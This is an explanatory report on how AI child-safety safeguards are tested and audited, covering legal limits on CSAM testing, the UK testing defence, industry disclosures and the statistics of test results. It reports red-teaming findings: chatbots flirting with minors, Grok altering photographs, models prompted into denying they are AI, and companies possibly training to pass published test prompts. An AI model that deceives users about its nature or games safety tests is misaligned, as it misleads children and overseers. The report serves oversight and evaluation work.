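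The usual answer to the objection that state laws differ is that a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. This works for the existing child-protection duties, since a company can forbid its chatbot to flirt with minors nationwide without breaking any law. It works less well for age checks, where one state may demand evidence that another state's privacy law discourages companies from collecting. A single federal standard would be better, provided it was at least as strict as the state laws it replaced. Overriding those laws first and promising a standard later would leave children with less protection in the meantime. Roughly the same thing happened in the UK when Parliament dropped the chatbot offence in favour of regulations that ministers had not yet written.

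## Independent testing of whether the safeguards work

Anyone can ask a chatbot persona whether it is human, and an adult tester can register as a fifteen-year-old to see whether a chatbot flirts. Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is legally risky, because asking for it may be a crime even if the generator refuses. The public therefore has less evidence about the safeguard against CSAM, the most serious of the three harms, than about the other two.

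### Who may handle abuse material

Kale and colleagues summarise what four groups may do, mainly under US law.

| | Hold CSAM | Use its hashes | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Generally no | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Hotlines such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

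The most direct test is to ask a model for CSAM and see what it produces, but only the police are allowed to do this. In its answers to Portnoff and Simpson, Meta explains that federal law prohibits creating CSAM or attempting to create it, even to test a child safety system.

These restrictions also make it hard to compare companies' safeguards. In most areas of AI safety, researchers publish a standard set of test cases that anyone can run a model on. Nobody can publish a set of abuse images, and Kale and colleagues found no public benchmark even for organisations that may lawfully hold the material. If two companies each claim to catch 95% of abuse images, one may have used a much easier test set than the other.

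Changing the law would not protect testers from the lasting trauma that looking at this material can cause. Software can write test prompts and grade some of the results, so people have to see fewer of them. But image models often respond unpredictably to unusual requests, so Kale and colleagues think thorough testing still needs people.

### What testers do instead

Developers and researchers use several lawful substitutes, each of which leaves out part of the answer.

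| Substitute | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a harmless stand-in, such as a child wearing glasses | Whether the model can combine two concepts | Whether the safeguards block the forbidden combination |
| Send text to the prompt filter without connecting the image model | Whether the filter catches the request | What the model would make of a request that got through |
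| Use photographs of adults who have agreed to the test | Whether the service will undress a real person | Whether it treats children's photographs more strictly |
| Have a hotline run a classifier on real abuse images | How many of those images the classifier catches | Whether a generator can make new ones |
| Trace abuse images found online to the model that made them | That the model's safeguards failed | How often they fail |

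Stand-ins are useful for studying data filtering, as in the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, but they show little about a finished product. A company may train its model to refuse requests for sexual images of children, but it has no reason to make the model refuse requests for images of children in glasses. A test with a stand-in therefore measures what the model could do if nothing stopped it, but doesn't test the refusals and filters meant to stop it.

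Tests with adults come closer to real misuse. Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, using the actual product with all its filters on. The results were alarming, but a service might comply with such a request for an adult and block the same request for a child.

Hotlines can provide the best evidence on detection because they have real abuse material. NCMEC's help made it possible to discover that OpenAI's image classifier missed far more abuse images of Black children. Tests on harmless pictures could not have shown this. However, a hotline can test only the detector, not the model that generates the content.

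Kale and colleagues suggest tracing AI-generated abuse images to the models that made them to measure safeguards across the industry. However, offenders remove identifying marks, and a popular model will turn up more often because more people use it. Analysts would need to adjust for the number of users before calling one company's safeguards worse than another's.

Some proposed methods would test an image generator without producing a finished image. A tester might stop the generator partway through and examine the unfinished picture for signs of a forbidden combination. Researchers could also study the model's internal workings, but Kale and colleagues found no work that does this to check whether a model can make CSAM. Researchers who looked for abuse-trained models to try this on could face legal risks.

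### The UK's technology testing defence

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether an AI can produce CSAM. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence that authorised testers could use if charged with generating an abuse image during authorised work.

A tester may use the power to investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create illegal material, for example when a suspicious model is found on a forum. A tester may also check whether a tool could be used to create such material, whatever its maker intended. The second purpose matters more for consumer products, since hardly any mainstream image generator was built to create abuse material.

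Ministers can authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test safeguards, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. They can also authorise civil servants. The Act doesn't limit the kinds of organisation that may apply, but it doesn't protect journalists or academics who test without authorisation.

A minister told the House of Lords that authorisation would come with "rigorous conditions", according to Parallel Parliament. The Act leaves those conditions to the regulations, or to ministers when they authorise a tester. Ministers may suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover their costs, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Sensible conditions would cover who may see the images, where testers store them, when they delete them and what support their staff receive.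 High fees would be a mistake because a small charity might be unable to pay them.

Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government widened an earlier version of the defence to include advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The defence can also cover the new offence of possessing an abuse image generator, so an authorised charity could keep such a model to study it.

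The power to make regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers use it, and they appear not to have done so by early December 2026. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft of the regulations. Ministers must then authorise each tester, which doesn't require a vote.

One set of rules would apply across the UK. Ministers in London must consult the Scottish government about matters within its powers but don't need its consent. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* records the UK government's argument that separate regimes could create different standards and that requiring consent could slow the system down. The Scottish committee replied that the two parliaments could have passed matching rules. That is a reasonable objection, but one regime will be simpler for the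 few organisations likely to apply.

A more serious criticism is that testing remains voluntary. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to go further, and the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should not be optional. Section 111 doesn't require any developer to test a model or publish the results, so a company that expects an embarrassing outcome can choose not to test.

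An authorised charity could partly make up for this by testing open-weight models, which it can download without the developer's cooperation. Hosted services are harder to test because, unless the company agreed to the test, its filters would block many of the requests, and it might ban the tester and report them to NCMEC. The defence also applies only to UK offences. If a tester in London used a model on a server in Virginia, the test might create an illegal image in the United States.

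The defence is therefore likely to be most useful to testers who run open-weight models on computers in the UK. That would still be valuable, because offenders mostly use open-weight models.

### American proposals for a legal shield

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, says American testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limits. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, she calls for a narrow federal safe harbour law that would protect companies from prosecution when they test their models for CSAM. Arkansas already exempts adversarial testing from its law against possessing CSAM. But a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution, so the exemption is of little use to a company deciding whether to run a test.

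In July 2025 Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill on a related problem. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*, it would give legal protection to companies that act in good faith and follow new guidelines on removing CSAM from training data. This could reassure a developer who fears that searching its dataset will turn up illegal images. As described, the bill would not let the developer ask a finished model to make such images.

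The main objection to any legal shield for testers is that an offender might claim to be a researcher, or a careless company might let test images leak. The UK addresses the first risk by having ministers approve testers in advance. A safe harbour that protected anyone who met certain conditions would let more people test, and sooner, but a court might have to decide afterwards who had been a real tester. For material this harmful, prior approval seems worth the delay. Congress could combine the two approaches by protecting organisations that register with the Justice Department and agree to inspections.

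### What companies promised in April 2024

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human persuaded leading AI companies to adopt child safety principles for developing, releasing and maintaining their models. One principle commits the companies to "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing", within the limits of the law, to find out whether their models can produce abuse material.

Thorn (2025) lists eleven participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. xAI, which makes Grok, is not among them. The two nonprofits recommended a progress report every three months. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed, and the others chose annual reports.

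The first annual report, by Portnoff and Simpson, covers April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn sent companies a survey and interviewed some of them afterwards, but didn't check their answers. Companies could link to their existing transparency reports instead. The chapter on developing models contains no survey answers from Amazon, Microsoft or Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, so Thorn's survey doesn't cover how Stability AI tests its models.

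The answers about testing vary greatly in how much they reveal.

| Company | What it told Thorn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | It wrote over 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024 | How many responses broke the rules |
| Anthropic | It stress-tested 100% of its models | How many prompts it used and what it found |
| Meta | Its testing is as extensive as the law permits and "highly effective" | Any figures |
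| OpenAI | It tests its image, video, audio and text models | Any figures |
| Metaphysic | It ran two trial exercises | What it found |

Google's figure of 700,000 responses shows how much it tested, but not how many of those responses were failures. Anthropic's 100% is the share of its models that it tested, so a model tested with ten prompts would count the same as one tested with ten thousand. Anthropic also reported 859 detections of CSAM in user submissions, which led to 859 reports to NCMEC. This is evidence that its detection works at least some of the time, but the number it missed is unknown.

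Thorn compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed. In the chapter on development, it made this comparison for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, and found that none of them had checked whether its provenance marks could withstand deliberate misuse. Metaphysic had also not begun consistent red teaming, which it planned to start in early 2025. The chapter lists no such gaps for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI because it contains no comparison for them, so it does not show that they did better than the smaller companies that agreed to be examined.

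A clean result can be weak evidence that safeguards work. Thorn saw no gap between Civitai's commitments on stress testing and its actions, but Civitai doesn't develop its own models, so it had nothing to test under those commitments. Its main risk comes from models that other people upload, which the report covers separately.

Thorn isn't disinterested either, since it sells detection tools to technology companies. But the exercise has established what companies ought to report. Thorn also hopes that technical standards, including its December 2025 protocol with the UK's AI Security Institute, will "enable third-party audits". Auditors would need standards specific enough to check, such as a requirement to test every new model before release and record each failure, rather than a promise to "test for child safety".

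### Compulsory answers in Australia

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can require companies to report on how they keep users safe. In October 2025 the commissioner sent notices to four companion chatbot companies, Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI, Chai Research and Chub AI, asking how they protect children from harms including sexual conversations. The commissioner could seek penalties of up to A$825,000 a day against companies that failed to comply.

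The threat of a fine is credible, because eSafety fined X A$610,500 in 2023 for failing to properly answer an earlier notice about child abuse material. The notices have also produced figures that companies hadn't volunteered. Google gave the first public figure for its Gemini AI, disclosing that it received 86 user reports of suspected child abuse material made with Gemini between April 2023 and February 2024. These were suspicions, and most people who make such material won't report themselves, so the figure is a poor guide to the true amount.

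Compulsory notices have two advantages over Thorn's survey. The regulator chooses the questions, so companies can't avoid awkward ones, and it can ask competitors the same questions. But the companies still supply the answers, and a regulator that doesn't run its own tests may not notice misleading ones. Kale and colleagues add that disclosure rules without clear standards may produce answers too vague to be useful. It would be better to ask for the number of tests and failures than for a description of the company's "approach".

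### Who tests role-play and disclosure

Testing whether a chatbot will flirt with a child or deny being an AI doesn't require anyone to make illegal images, which means many more people can do it. These testers differ in what they can see, how they test and who pays them.

| Tester | Access | Usual method | Can others repeat it? | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charities and campaign groups | Ordinary accounts, often registered to children | Adults write as teenagers and score the replies | Partly, if they publish their prompts and scoring rules | Donations, grants and sometimes AI companies |
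| Journalists | Ordinary accounts, leaked documents and former staff | Long conversations and interviews | Rarely | Readers, advertising and sometimes licensing deals with AI companies |
| Academics and government researchers | Often the model itself, without the consumer app | Many repeated questions under controlled instructions | Usually | Universities, governments and sometimes AI companies |
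| Regulators | Internal records they can demand | Formal questions, sometimes with their own tests | Seldom, because much of the evidence is confidential | Governments or fees from industry |

#### Access and method

A tester with an ordinary account uses the same product a child would, with its age checks, hidden instructions and filters in place. But the tester can't tell which safeguard produced a reply. If ChatGPT refuses a romantic request, the refusal could come from the model's training or from the teen settings, and a change to either could stop ChatGPT from refusing.

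Researchers who connect to a model directly can change one instruction at a time and measure the effect. Studies by Gausen and colleagues and the *RealityTest* team used this method and found that a single sentence could stop a model from disclosing that it was an AI. However, they tested models rather than finished apps, which might add a label or filter.

Journalists are the least systematic testers, but they can find out why a product behaves badly. Hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots could show that the chatbots flirted with minors, but only the internal document Reuters obtained could show that Meta's rules allowed it. Regulators and courts can get similar documents by legal order, though usually much later.

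Testers may also break a company's terms of service by registering a false age or sending large numbers of harmful requests. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies protect good-faith testers from account bans and legal action. That seems reasonable for tests of role-play and AI disclosure, because a company shouldn't be able to end an investigation of its product by closing the investigator's account.

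#### Repeating a test

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and the company may change the model between tests. Testers therefore need to ask each question several times and publish the date, the model's name and the age on the account. They also need to publish the full conversation, because a reply that looks shocking in a screenshot may have come after the user had encouraged it for fifty messages.

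If a tester publishes every prompt, a company could train its model to handle those prompts while it still fails on similar ones. The tester can instead publish most of them and keep some secret for the next round. If the model improves much more on the published prompts than on the secret ones, the company probably trained it to handle the published prompts without improving its safeguards more generally.

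People also disagree about what counts as romantic. Suppose two raters each label 10% of replies as romantic. If they labelled at random, they would still agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of replies. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agreed on 90% of replies, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These raters would often disagree about the replies that matter, despite their high overall agreement. The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens did not measure this agreement, so it is hard to tell how much its scores depended on who rated the replies.

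#### Money and independence

The Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from companies it rates but says it remains editorially independent. Its parent organisation, Common Sense Media, has also worked with OpenAI on child safety since 2024.

The institute nevertheless gave ChatGPT its worst rating, which is good evidence that the money didn't buy a favourable result in this case. The rating doesn't rule out less visible effects, such as a decision to test one product before another or to leave out a feature. The institute could reduce this concern by publishing its test plan before testing begins and listing how much each funder gives.

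Organisations that refuse industry money can also be biased. A campaign group that wants a ban has reason to choose the worst characters on a service, and a newspaper has reason to lead with the most disturbing conversation. This selection doesn't make the conversations false, but it makes such tests more reliable as proof that a failure can happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

### What a clean test can show

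Suppose a tester checks 4,000 conversations, drawn at random from everything users do on a service, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^4,000

The highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. For small values of p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so

e^(−np) = 0.05
np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3
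p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 4,000 conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that could mean up to 7,500 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

| Random conversations with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day among 10 million conversations |
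|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 7,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the person or software grading the conversations notices every failure. If the grader missed half of the failures, the upper limit for 4,000 conversations would double to 0.15%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 4,000 messages came from only 100 long chats, and messages in the same chat tended to pass or fail together, the test would be closer to 100 trials than 4,000, and the upper limit would be about 3%.

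Small improvements are also hard to detect. Suppose a company says an update cut its failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. An outsider would need about 4,700 independent trials before the update and another 4,700 after it to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference by the usual statistical standard. A charity that runs a few dozen conversations in each round can detect a severe decline in safety, but not an improvement this small.

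#### Why chosen prompts are different

None of these calculations applies directly to Google's 700,000 responses or the institute's 4,000 prompts, because people chose what to ask. A tester who looks for weak points will see more failures than an ordinary user would, but one who can't imagine how offenders behave may see fewer than occur. Kale and colleagues warn that test prompts may not resemble what offenders write.

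Random samples have the opposite weakness, since they contain hardly any attempts at misuse. The number of failures a day is

N × a × f

where N is the number of conversations, a is the share that attempt the misuse, and f is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose N is 10 million, a is one in 10,000 and f is 20%. There would be 1,000 attempts a day and 200 failures. But a random sample of 4,000 conversations would contain an average of only 0.4 attempts, and would have about a 92% chance of containing no failures at all. The tester would probably report a perfect score for a safeguard that fails one time in five.

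If the tester instead made 500 realistic attempts, about 100 would succeed, which is enough to estimate the success rate, f, to within about four percentage points. The tester still wouldn't know how many users make such attempts, which only the company can estimate from its own records.

A good estimate of the harm combines how often attempts succeed, which outsiders can measure if their own attempts are realistic, with how common attempts are, which companies can publish. In most countries, outsiders can't lawfully run these tests for CSAM. Companies may struggle to count romantic conversations that develop over weeks, because their classifiers miss many of them.

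### Do audit duties cover child safety?

An auditor with legal access could both test the product and inspect the company's records. But requiring companies to hire an auditor helps children only if the auditor must examine child safety.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties to protect minors, and could include Grok's public replies on X. It wouldn't include a companion app with two million users, or a chatbot that the law doesn't treat as a platform or search engine, even if their safeguards worked badly.

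Laws on the most capable AI models tend to focus on other risks. California's SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An outside assessor could examine everything a company does about those risks without checking how its chatbot talks to minors. Abuse images and romantic role-play usually harm children one at a time, so they fall below a threshold based on a single incident, however many children are harmed in total.

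In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California ballot measure that would require independent audits of child safety in AI products. This is a better model than adding a line about children to a law on catastrophes, because the two kinds of risk need different experts and tests. The partnership was unusual because OpenAI would be audited under the measure and Common Sense Media runs an institute that rates such products. Such a law should bar companies from choosing auditors that depend on them for money.

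Kale and colleagues warn that very narrow audit requirements will soon be out of date, while broad ones will lead to inconsistent enforcement. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by specifying what an auditor must report and leaving the tests themselves to standards that experts can update. The report should give the number of trials, how the auditor chose them, how many failed, and the highest failure rate consistent with the results. For CSAM, it should also state which tests the law prevented the auditor from running, so that readers don't mistake an untested safeguard for one that passed.
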